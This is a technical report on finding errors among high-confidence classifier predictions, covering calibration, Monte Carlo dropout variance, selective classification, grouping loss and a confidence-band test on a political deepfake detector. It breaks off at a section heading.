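# Finding the errors among high-confidence predictions: second uncertainty estimates, abstention and human review

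## Confidence, calibration and a second estimate of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a photograph as genuine or synthetic, or a brain scan as showing one of three kinds of tumour or none. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which assign a probability to every category and output the category with the highest. That highest probability is the predicted confidence. Organisations use it to decide which answers to act on automatically and which to pass to a person.

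Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence, and this confidence is accurate on average. About 50 of the predictions are then wrong. A reviewer cannot use confidence to find them, because it is the same for all 1,000, and checking 100 at random will find about five. To do better, the reviewer needs a second number that tends to differ between right and wrong predictions. Researchers have tried several such estimates of uncertainty, many of them based on repeated predictions by one model or on disagreement among several models.

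### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a network produces a raw score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two categories, the calculation simplifies to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single logit, and z = 2.94 gives p = 0.95.

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that answers at 0.95 are right 95 times in 100. When they are, and when the same holds at every other level of confidence, the model is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

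P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true category and P̂ the confidence. The probability on the left is an average over all the inputs that receive confidence p. So the condition can hold while some inputs at 0.95 are nearly safe and others are much riskier, a situation that gives rise to what statisticians call grouping loss.

The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

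ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence are 92% right and another 1,000 at 0.75 are 70% right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.03 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.04. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, against 4.85% for a five-layer network of an older design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly and can then lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

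The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event is "the answer was right", a right answer at 0.95 scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025, so the 1,000 predictions above average 0.0475. Suppose a second model gives the same answers and makes the same 50 errors, but assigns 0.99 to 800 predictions, of which 8 are wrong, and 0.79 to the other 200, of which 42 are wrong. Both models have an ECE of zero, but the second has a lower Brier score, 0.0411. It is also much more useful to the reviewer, who can find 42 of the 50 errors by reading 200 cases.

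The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature, before the softmax. An engineer chooses the temperature that minimises the average of −log(probability given to the true category) on a held-out set of labelled examples. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. For example, with two categories and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the method to a test of calibration that David Cox published in 1958, and prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always leaves the model's answers unchanged.

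Temperature scaling does not help find the 50 errors, though. With two categories, it moves all 1,000 predictions from 0.95 to 0.81, whether they are right or wrong. With more categories, two inputs with the same top probability can separate slightly after scaling if the rest of their probability is spread differently across the other categories. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on when models should decline to answer, Rabanser (2025) concludes that simple calibration after training cannot correct a faulty ranking of predictions, and that correcting it requires a more reliable uncertainty signal.

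Good calibration on one test set also may not last. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data drifted from the training distribution. Even without drift, recalibration can make calibration worse. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gardoș (2026) fitted a temperature to a detector of synthetic political images, and its ECE on the test set rose from 0.067 to 0.148. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro report that calibration is fairly good after the first phase of training, but that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning may worsen it.

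### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on while the network makes predictions. The procedure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs as follows for a task with two categories:

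1. Pass the input through the network with a random set of units switched off, and record the probability of one fixed category.
2. Do this T times on the same input, with a fresh random set each time, to get probabilities p₁ to p_T.
3. Use the mean of the T probabilities as the prediction, and their variance as the second estimate.

The formulas, in the form Gardoș gives them, are

mean: μ = (1/T) Σ pₜ

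variance: σ² = (1/T) Σ pₜ² − μ²

binary entropy: H = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

Suppose five runs on one input give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80. Their mean μ is 0.95. Their squares average 0.90814, and subtracting 0.95² = 0.9025 leaves a variance of 0.00564, or a standard deviation of about 0.075. A second input gives 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.95. Both inputs have a mean of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.199, but the second has a variance of only 0.00004, about 140 times smaller. The method assumes that inputs like the first are wrong more often than inputs like the second.

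The entropies are the same because, with two categories, entropy depends only on the mean. It is therefore predicted confidence on another scale and cannot separate predictions with the same mean. Variance can separate them, but it also depends partly on confidence. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, σ² cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), which is 0.24 at a mean of 0.60 and 0.0475 at 0.95. This limit explains some of the tendency for less confident predictions to have higher variance.

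Gal and Ghahramani showed that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of functions compatible with the data instead of settling on one. These functions diverge far from the training data, so in theory the variance can be high there even when a single function gives a probability of 1. Gardoș does not rely on this interpretation, because the variance may partly reflect the injected noise, and tests only whether variance is associated with errors on held-out images. Gardoș also keeps dropout active throughout the network and uses 20 runs, while some others apply it in only one late layer, so their variances may not measure the same thing.

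In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, with the same design and data but different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They average the networks' probabilities to get the prediction, and the variance formula above, applied across networks instead of runs, measures how much the networks disagree. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a standard way to make ensemble members differ, made performance worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their tests, the ensembles' probabilities were as good as or better than those from Monte Carlo dropout. However, the default ensemble requires training five networks, while Monte Carlo dropout needs only one and some extra computation per input.

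### Coverage and selective risk

A reviewer or an automatic rule can use any of these scores to withhold a decision, which is to say abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair: a classifier f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers on input x and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities then describe its performance:

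coverage = E[g(X)], the share of cases it answers

selective risk = E[loss · g(X)] / coverage, the error rate among those answers

Coverage and selective risk need to be read together, because a rule can always lower its error rate by answering fewer cases. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a classifier on 1,000 brain images, of which it got 34 wrong. The rule withheld every prediction with confidence below 0.6 or entropy above 1.0. That removed 18 predictions, 12 of them errors. Coverage was 98.2%, and selective risk fell from 3.40% to 2.24% (22 errors in 982). Withholding 18 predictions at random would have left the risk at 3.40% on average. The result should probably be given less weight, because the surviving records do not show which data Alshamlan used to choose the thresholds, and it may have been the test images.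 The 22 remaining errors passed both thresholds, so they are the kind of error this report is about. The rule also computes confidence and entropy from a single output of the network, so it has no repeated runs or other models that might have caught these errors.

A single pair of thresholds gives one point on the risk-coverage curve. To draw the full curve, one sorts the predictions from least to most uncertain, accepts them in that order, and plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. If the uncertainty score is useful, the risk is low at low coverage and rises towards the overall error rate as coverage approaches 100%, whereas a worthless score gives a flat curve.

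### History of the reject option

The option to abstain long predates deep learning. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. El-Yaniv and Wiener credit that paper and Chow's 1970 paper as among the earliest studies of abstention. They developed a theory of which combinations of risk and coverage are achievable when labels contain no noise and the true rule is among the candidates. In that setting, the best way to guarantee zero error is to answer only where every candidate rule that fits the training data agrees. This method tests for disagreement instead of setting a threshold on confidence, but it can reject every case when there are infinitely many candidates. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied abstention to deep networks, using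 a procedure that searches for a threshold and guarantees a chosen error rate with high probability, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the procedure could guarantee at most 2% error (counting an answer as right if the true category was among the model's top five) while answering almost 60% of cases.

### Ranking errors overall and at equal confidence

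Geifman and El-Yaniv also compared plain softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout variance as the score for deciding when to abstain. On two sets of small photographs, the risk-coverage curves were nearly identical. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the model's first choice was wrong 10% of the time with confidence as the score and more than 20% of the time with variance. The ImageNet result counts against replacing confidence with variance, but it doesn't show whether adding variance to confidence would help, because they never used the two together.

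The same gap affects the most common measure of how well a score finds errors, the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to errors has an AUROC of 0.5. If two errors have variances of 0.006 and 0.002, and three correct predictions have variances of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0005, the error has the higher variance in five of the six pairs of an error and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is 0.83.

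Suppose we add 1,000 predictions at 55% confidence, of which 450 are wrong, to the 1,000 at 95%. Suppose also that a score is higher for every prediction in the 55% group than for any in the 95% group, but random within each group. Its AUROC over all 2,000 predictions is 0.77, which looks respectable. Among the 1,000 predictions at 95%, its AUROC is 0.5, so a reviewer who used the score to look for the 50 errors would do no better than by picking predictions at random.

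Real detectors can come close to this. On one of Gardoș's two networks, entropy reached an error-detection AUROC of 1.0000 over the whole test set and variance reached 0.9995. With two categories, entropy ranks predictions in the same order as confidence, so confidence had the same AUROC and variance could not improve on it. Gardoș warns against reading such figures as evidence about predictions at a fixed level of confidence. Low-confidence predictions have both high uncertainty scores and high error rates, and they dominate the overall figure. Within a narrow range of confidence, differences in confidence no longer help separate errors from correct predictions, so a second estimate has to find the errors by itself.

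## When predictions of equal confidence carry unequal risk

A second estimate helps a reviewer only if it changes the chance of error at a given level of confidence. Write c for the predicted confidence and u for the second estimate. Then u adds information if

P(error | c, u) ≠ P(error | c)

for values of c and u that occur often enough to have positive probability. In words, predictions with confidence c and a particular value of u are wrong more often, or less often, than predictions with confidence c in general. If the two sides are equal everywhere, the reviewer can throw u away and lose nothing.

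Of the 1,000 predictions at 0.95 in the earlier example, 50 are wrong. Suppose a signal flags 200 of the 1,000. If 42 of the flagged predictions and 8 of the other 800 are wrong, the error rate is 21% with the flag and 1% without it, compared with 5% for the whole group, so the flag adds information. If instead 10 of the flagged predictions and 40 of the others are wrong, the error rate is 5% in both groups and the flag adds no information.

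This definition allows high values of u to mark riskier predictions at 0.95 confidence and safer ones at 0.70, although a rule that treated every high value as a warning would then do harm at 0.70. It also allows u to measure something other than uncertainty. Suppose a detector labels equal numbers of images synthetic and genuine at 0.95 confidence, and 2% of the synthetic labels and 8% of the genuine ones are wrong. The label itself then adds information. A variance that happened to be higher for images labelled genuine would also add information, even if it had no other connection with errors.

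### Signals that seem to add information

Binary entropy, like any other score computed from confidence alone, fails this test because it gives the same value to predictions of equal confidence.

With three or more categories, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 give an entropy of 0.325, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.394. Entropy could therefore help identify the riskier predictions among those of equal confidence, but only counting errors can show whether it does.

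A wide spread of variances among predictions of equal confidence is not evidence that variance adds information about errors. For example, variance might depend only on confidence, as in 0.1c(1 − c), which is 0.024 at a confidence of 0.60 and 0.00475 at 0.95. This variance ranks errors across a whole test set exactly as well as confidence does, and it is constant at any fixed confidence. If random noise unrelated to errors is added, predictions at 0.95 will have different variances. An analyst can then sort them into a low half and a high half, but each half will still be wrong 5% of the time.

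Whether variance adds information can also depend on which probability is used as the confidence. An ordinary prediction, with dropout off, gives one probability, whereas Monte Carlo dropout gives an average over runs. Suppose one input has a logit of 5 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, a second input always has a logit of 3, and the ordinary prediction gives both a logit of 3. The ordinary confidence is then 0.953 for both, but the average probability over runs is 0.862 for the first input and 0.953 for the second. If those averages are accurate, variance separates a 14% risk of error from a 5% risk at equal ordinary confidence. It would add nothing for a reviewer who already used the average as the confidence, because the two inputs would already have different confidences. Anyone who claims that variance adds information therefore has to specify which confidence they are comparing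 it with.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

How much could any second estimate add? The theory of scoring rules gives an upper limit. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split a classifier's expected loss into parts with different causes, and Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, use the three-part version of that split. It needs three probabilities. For the event "the answer is right", they are:

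- S, the score that the classifier gives, which here is the predicted confidence
- C, the share of answers that are right among all inputs with score S
- Q, the true probability that the answer is right, given everything in the input

C is the average of Q over all the inputs that share a score. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score splits as follows:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²]

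expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The split comes from writing S − Y as (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y) and squaring the sum, which gives the three squares above and three cross products. The two products that contain Q − Y average to zero because Q is the mean of Y for a given input. The product of S − C and C − Q averages to zero because C is the mean of Q for a given score. A similar split holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning every loss whose average is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probabilities.

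Calibration loss arises when the score is wrong on average. Irreducible loss remains even for a model that knows Q, because inputs with identical features can have different outcomes. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces the term to 2014 work by Kull and Flach, who advised training a new model to reduce this loss. Their 2015 paper also has a four-part version, which separates out the calibration loss that disappears when one shifts the scores so that their average matches the actual frequency of each class.

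Kull and Flach's main example has eight cases, each with two features. A model computes its score for the positive class as 0.3 times the first feature and ignores the second. Four cases score 0.9. Two of these have a second feature of 2 and a true probability of 1.0, and the other two have a second feature of 1 and a true probability of 0.5. The remaining four cases all score 0.3 and have a true probability of 0.5. On the one-class scale used here, the Brier score of 0.25 consists of about 0.031 calibration loss, 0.031 grouping loss and 0.188 irreducible loss. Kull and Flach add up the squared errors for both classes, so their figures are twice as large.

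A second model in the example gives 0.4 instead of 0.3 to the last four cases. This lowers the calibration loss to 0.016 but doesn't change the grouping loss, because both models group the cases the same way. A reviewer who could see the second feature would do better than either model, because at a score of 0.9 all the risk is in the two cases where that feature is 1.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes grouping loss as the information lost when a model compresses an input into a score. In one of its examples, a calibrated classifier gives every input the same score, although the true probability is 0.9 for some inputs and 0.1 for others. If the two kinds are equally common, that score is 0.5 and the grouping loss is 0.16.

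A second estimate computed from the input can use only the information the input contains, so grouping loss limits how much it can help. If the grouping loss is zero, every input at a given confidence has the same chance of error, and no function of the input can identify some as riskier than others. The random choices in Monte Carlo dropout don't help, because they are unrelated to the true label. Finding errors that belong to the irreducible part of the loss requires new evidence, such as a second photograph or the file's history.

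### Two groups at a confidence of 0.7

Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier whose predictions at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. The inputs at that level fall into two regions, and the predictions are right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If the regions are equally common, each region's accuracy is 0.1 away from the average, so the Brier grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01 (or 0.02 if one counts both classes). There is no calibration loss at this level. If the true probability is constant within each region, the irreducible loss is the average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.20, and the total Brier loss is 0.21.

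Grouping accounts for less than a twentieth of the loss, but the split is still useful. Of 1,000 such predictions, 300 are wrong, with 200 in the weaker region and 100 in the stronger. A reviewer with time for 500 cases would find 200 errors by reading the weaker region, compared with about 150 by choosing cases at random.

For two groups in general, the grouping loss between them is

w(1 − w)d²

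where w is the share of predictions in one group and d is the difference between the groups' error rates. The flag that marked 200 of 1,000 predictions, with error rates of 21% and 1%, gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.0064. That is exactly the difference between the Brier scores of the two models in the earlier example, 0.0475 and 0.0411. The second of those models had already used the flag, in effect, by giving 0.79 to the risky predictions and 0.99 to the rest.

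Because d is squared, differences that matter a lot to a reviewer can produce a very small grouping loss. For example, two groups of equal size at 0.95 confidence, with error rates of 0.5% and 9.5%, have a grouping loss of only 0.002.

### Estimating a lower bound

Nobody can compute grouping loss directly, because Q is unknown. The data usually contain one label per input, and one label can't show whether an answer had a 60% or an 80% chance of being right. The average of Q over a region of similar inputs is easier, since it is just the share of right answers in that region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues build their method on this fact. For any way of dividing the inputs at a given score into regions, they prove that

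grouping loss = variation between regions + variation within regions

with both parts zero or more. Variation between regions is therefore a lower bound on the total. In the example at 0.7, the bound is 0.01, and the true figure is higher if either region mixes easier and harder inputs.

For the vision networks, the procedure goes like this:

1. Divide the labelled test data into two halves with similar distributions of confidence, and sort the predictions into 15 bins by confidence.
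2. On one half, fit a decision tree within each bin. The tree looks at the network's internal features, taken from the layer before the output, and searches for regions where the share of right answers differs.
3. On the other half, measure the share of right answers in each region, and compute how much those shares vary around the average of the bin.
4. Subtract a correction for chance differences between regions, and another for the variation that the bins create by merging slightly different confidences.

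Splitting the data in half matters because a tree can always find regions that separate right from wrong answers in the data used to fit it. Even with the split, the estimate needs a correction for chance. Suppose 100 predictions, all with a true 5% risk, are split at random into two groups of 50. Their error rates will typically differ by about four percentage points, and the uncorrected calculation will give an average grouping loss of 0.0005 when the true value is zero. In simulations where the true grouping loss was known, the corrected bound came close to it when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected figure was much too high.

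A clearly positive value of the bound shows that inputs at the same confidence carry different risks, but a value near zero may mean that the tree failed to find the right regions. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) prefers a simpler split of a model's loss into calibration and sharpness, partly because this is easier to estimate. But a reviewer wants to know how much of the remaining error a better signal could find, which requires separating the grouping part from the irreducible part.

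### Measurements on vision and language networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet and to BART, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a question belongs to a stated topic. These networks were already standard when the final version of the paper appeared in 2023, so the results come from an older generation of models. The image tests used the ordinary ImageNet validation set, a set of corrupted copies called ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet categories. ConvNeXt and ViT are two image network designs.

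| Network and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, lower bound | Bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary images | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, images with heavy artificial snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, ordinary images | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
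| ViT L-16, images with heavy artificial snow | 40.9% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| BART, topics seen in fine-tuning | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration brought the calibration loss to about zero in every row but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss. If it maps different scores to different new scores, as temperature scaling does with two categories, the same inputs stay grouped together and the grouping loss stays the same. If it merges scores, the grouping loss can increase.

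Grouping loss was also large on unfamiliar data and small or absent on familiar data. For ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet-R, a bound of 0.055 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the one-class scale. So among inputs with the same confidence, the chance of being right typically differed from the average by at least 23 percentage points. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked at the images and found that the regions seemed to reflect how realistic a picture was or what kind of rendition it showed. The networks did better than average on sketches, for example, and worse on embroidery and tattoos.

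The figures are too coarse to show that a second estimate would find nothing on ordinary data. A loss as small as 0.002 could come from two equal-sized groups with error rates of 0.5% and 9.5%. Several networks in the ordinary-image test have estimated losses of −0.001, and because the true loss cannot be negative, those estimates are off by at least 0.001. The estimates also average over all levels of confidence, while the reviewer cares most about the highest.

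A large grouping loss does not by itself justify using predictive variance. The decision tree used labels to search for any feature that separated right from wrong answers. Predictive variance is a single number computed without those labels, and it may or may not distinguish the regions that the tree found. The later comparison of signals covers how much grouping loss large language models have and which signals detect it.

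### Why variance adds nothing for an ideal forecaster

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that variance should help at all. Consider a perfect Bayesian model with two categories. It has a set of candidate functions, each of which gives a probability pθ(x) that input x belongs to category 1, and it weights the candidates by how probable they are after seeing the training data D. Its prediction μ is the weighted mean of those probabilities, and its predictive variance v is their weighted variance. The argument has two premises:

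1. The mean μ is the true posterior probability of category 1, given x and D. This holds if the prior and the model are correct and the calculation is exact.
2. The variance v depends only on x and D, so it contains no evidence that the mean has not already taken into account.

Now look only at the inputs with a particular mean and a particular variance. By the law of iterated expectation, one can find the frequency of category 1 among them by first taking its probability for each input and then averaging those probabilities:

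P(Y = 1 | μ, v) = E[ P(Y = 1 | x, D) | μ, v ] = E[ μ | μ, v ] = μ

Here Y is the true category. The first step relies on premise 2 and the second on premise 1. The model's answer is wrong with probability 1 − max(μ, 1 − μ), which does not depend on the variance v.

For example, all the candidate functions might agree on a probability of 0.95 for one input, while for another, half the weight is on candidates that give 0.90 and half on candidates that give 1.00. The variance is 0 for the first input and 0.0025 for the second. But the chance of error for the second is half of 10% plus half of 0%, which is 5%, the same as for the first, because the mean probability already accounts for the disagreement.

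For this ideal model, the variance equals the expected squared distance between μ and the probability that the best candidate would give. A high variance is therefore a sign that 0.95 may be far from that probability, but it doesn't show whether 0.95 is too high or too low, and errors in the two directions cancel.

If high-variance predictions are nevertheless wrong more often at the same mean, at least one premise is false, usually because the model is faulty or only approximate. However, the argument averages over all the possibilities the model allows, while a test set comes from one actual world. Suppose 1,000 inputs all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether the pictures from a new camera share a certain flaw. If the probability of a correct prediction is either 0.90 or 1.00 for all of them, their error rate will be close to 10% or close to zero. That is about five points above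 or below the rate of a low-variance group at 5%, even for an ideal forecaster. The expected difference is still zero, because nobody could have predicted its direction.

A difference is much harder to explain this way if it has the same direction on many unrelated datasets, or if it persists after the model has learned from labels for some of the inputs. An ideal forecaster would use those labels to move its confidence towards 0.90 or 1.00, closing the gap. The same reasoning applies to the decision trees above. They were trained on ImageNet-R labels that the networks never had, so a network could have the grouping loss measured there even if it had made good use of its own training data.

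### How real networks depart from the ideal

If premise 1 holds and the mean is the true posterior probability, the model should be calibrated, apart from the kind of shared bad luck just described. This is easy to check, and Guo and colleagues found that many networks aren't calibrated. Recalibration isn't enough to make the premise true, because a calibrated score only has to be right on average over the inputs that share it.

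Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles can fail because neither is guaranteed to weight each function in proportion to its posterior probability. Engineers also choose the network's design and the implied prior largely because they work well in practice, and the true relationship between images and labels may be one the network cannot represent. On unfamiliar data, the functions can all agree on a wrong label.

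The reviewer needs to know whether the mean falls far enough toward 0.5 when there is little evidence. Suppose a network gives 0.95 to two groups of images, one similar to thousands of training examples and one similar to only a few. If a correct calculation would give 0.95 to the first group and 0.85 to the second, their error rates are 5% and 15%. If variance is also higher for the second group, the reviewer can use it to find the riskier predictions at equal confidence. This works here only because the mean didn't fully account for the lack of evidence. A method can also overestimate uncertainty and pull the mean too close to 0.5 for unfamiliar inputs, in which case high-variance predictions at 0.95 would be right more often than low-variance ones.

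Even an ideal model would show a small difference if its mean came from a limited number of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.075 between runs, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.017. An observed 0.95 may come from a true mean of 0.93 or 0.97, and this noise is larger for inputs with more variance. If inputs with a lower true mean are more common than inputs with a higher one, some of them will land in the 0.95 group by chance and raise its error rate.

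Premise 2 is easier to defend. Dropout masks and random starting weights add noise that is unrelated to the true labels, so they provide no evidence about those labels. The premise fails when the models behind the variance were trained on data that the model behind the confidence was not. For example, disagreement between a hospital's own classifier and one trained elsewhere may reflect thousands of additional scans, and could help find errors even if the hospital's classifier made the best possible use of its own data. The premise also fails when an analyst uses the test labels to choose the threshold between low and high variance, but this failure doesn't help find errors. The grouping then depends on the outcomes it is supposed to predict, so a difference between the groups can appear even when no real difference exists.

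A real difference in error rates between equally confident predictions shows that the premise fails, but the absence of a difference doesn't show that it holds. For example, a network could give 0.95 confidence to two groups of predictions that are each wrong 12% of the time. Variance would add nothing, but the network would still be far from ideal.

If predictions with the same confidence c have different error rates depending on the second estimate u, an engineer with enough labelled data can also use c and u together to calculate a better confidence. In the earlier example, 0.95 became 0.99 for some predictions and 0.79 for others. Once the new confidence is known, u gives no further information about the chance of error.

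### The balance and the weight of evidence

Philosophers of probability separated these two ideas long before neural networks. The economist Keynes makes the distinction in a chapter first published in 1921 and included in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. New evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but in either case, he writes, we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes calls this second quantity the weight of the argument, and it always increases when relevant evidence arrives. Peden (2018) warns that the similar phrase "weight of evidence" has other uses. In law it usually means the balance of the evidence for and against guilt, which is nearly the opposite of what Keynes meant.

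Suppose one forecast of 0.95 rests on the equivalent of 9,500 right answers and 500 wrong ones for similar inputs, and another on 19 right and one wrong. The balance of evidence is the same, but the first forecast has much more weight, meaning more evidence behind it. If a beta distribution represents each belief about the probability of a right answer, the variances are about 0.000005 and 0.0023. The chance that the next answer is wrong is still 5% in both cases. For Keynes, too, weight can rise while the probability falls, so extra weight doesn't by itself make a conclusion safer. By the iterated-expectation argument, lower variance doesn't by itself make a prediction safer either.

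The weight of the evidence behind a forecast affects how much the forecast changes when new evidence arrives. After one more wrong answer, the first forecast falls from 0.95 to 0.9499 and the second to 0.905. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if it would change little whichever of a given range of further facts one learned. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that the balance of evidence is reflected in how probable a person thinks something is, and its weight in how concentrated and stable their beliefs about the underlying chance are. A second look is more useful when new evidence could easily change the forecast, which matters when deciding what to send for human review.

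Variance is only a rough measure of weight, though, because new evidence adds weight but can also raise the variance. Suppose a forecaster is 98% sure that a system is right 99% of the time and gives a 2% chance that it is right only half the time. The mean is 0.98 and the variance is 0.005. If the system then makes a mistake, the two possibilities become about equally likely, the mean drops to 0.74 and the variance rises to 0.06.

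When an ideal forecaster gives two predictions the same confidence, they are equally likely to be wrong, even if one is based on less evidence. A real network may be wrong more often when it has less evidence, because it can report 0.95 for an unfamiliar image without having lowered its confidence enough to account for the lack of similar examples. Only labelled data can show whether the network's variance is also high for those images.

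## Confidence bands and variance partitions in a deepfake detector

The simplest way to find out from labelled data is to take predictions with nearly the same confidence and count how often the high-variance ones are wrong. Gardoș does this for a detector of political deepfakes, which are synthetic images that show public figures in invented scenes. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run each labelled test image through the network several times, and record the mean μ and the variance σ² of the resulting probabilities.
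2. Choose confidence bands that don't overlap, such as 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.85 to 0.95, and assign each prediction to the band that contains its mean.
3. Draw the same number of predictions at random from every band.
4. Sort the predictions in each band by variance, and divide them into a low-variance group and a high-variance group. This division is the variance partition.
5. Subtract the error rate of the low-variance group from the error rate of the high-variance group to get the error gap.
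6. Draw a new sample of the same size from the band, with replacement, and recompute the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps serves as a confidence interval. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with other partitions.

Suppose the confidence band from 0.85 to 0.95 contains 200 predictions. A split at the median variance puts 100 in each group, and 4 of the low-variance predictions and 12 of the high-variance ones are wrong. The error gap is 0.08, with a bootstrap interval from about 0.01 to 0.15. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

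The median split uses every prediction, but it also puts predictions with almost identical variances into different groups. Comparing the top 20% with the bottom 20% avoids this but uses only 80 of the 200 predictions. If 1 of the 40 low-variance predictions and 6 of the 40 high-variance ones are wrong, the gap in error rate rises to 0.125, but the interval widens to roughly 0.00 to 0.25. Trying several partitions shows whether the result depends on the choice of cutoff. Drawing equal numbers of predictions from each band prevents the gap in one band from looking more certain merely because that band has more data.

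### How the test came about

A reviewer proposed the band test in the correspondence that accompanies the article, Journal of High School Science's *Peer-Review* (2026). The reviewer objected that an early draft never compared error rates at a fixed confidence, and suggested checking whether high-variance predictions with confidence near 0.9 were wrong more often than low-variance ones. Gardoș split the predictions between 0.85 and 0.95 at the median variance and found more errors in the high-variance half for both networks.

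The reviewer objected that the median split was arbitrary and that the paper still looked like "a careful negative result dressed up as a conditional insight". As a last experiment, the reviewer asked for four confidence bands and four variance partitions, to show whether the effect was particular to the one combination Gardoș had tried. The article appeared on February 5, 2026, and Gardoș, its only author, posted it as a preprint five days later.

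### Images and networks

The images come from OpenFake, a public collection that, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), contains more than three million real images and about one million synthetic ones. Gardoș kept images whose captions, prompts or other metadata contained at least one of 18 keywords, such as "election", "parliament" or "macron". The final set has 4,000 images, half of them synthetic, which Gardoș randomly split into 2,800 for training, 600 for validation and 600 for testing.

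Because the images were divided at random, the same politicians, prompts and image generators can appear in both the training and the test images. The band test therefore covers familiar data, and a separate experiment covers generators absent from the training images. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured little or no grouping loss on familiar data, so any effect of variance in the band test should be small.

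Gardoș took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the fairly shallow 18-layer ResNet-18 and the deeper EfficientNet-B4, and trained all their weights further on the political images. Each network outputs the probability that an image is synthetic and labels it synthetic if that probability is at least 0.5. With predictions averaged over 20 dropout runs, EfficientNet-B4 was right on 96.5% of the test images (21 errors) and ResNet-18 on 92.7% (44 errors).

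### Error gaps in the four bands

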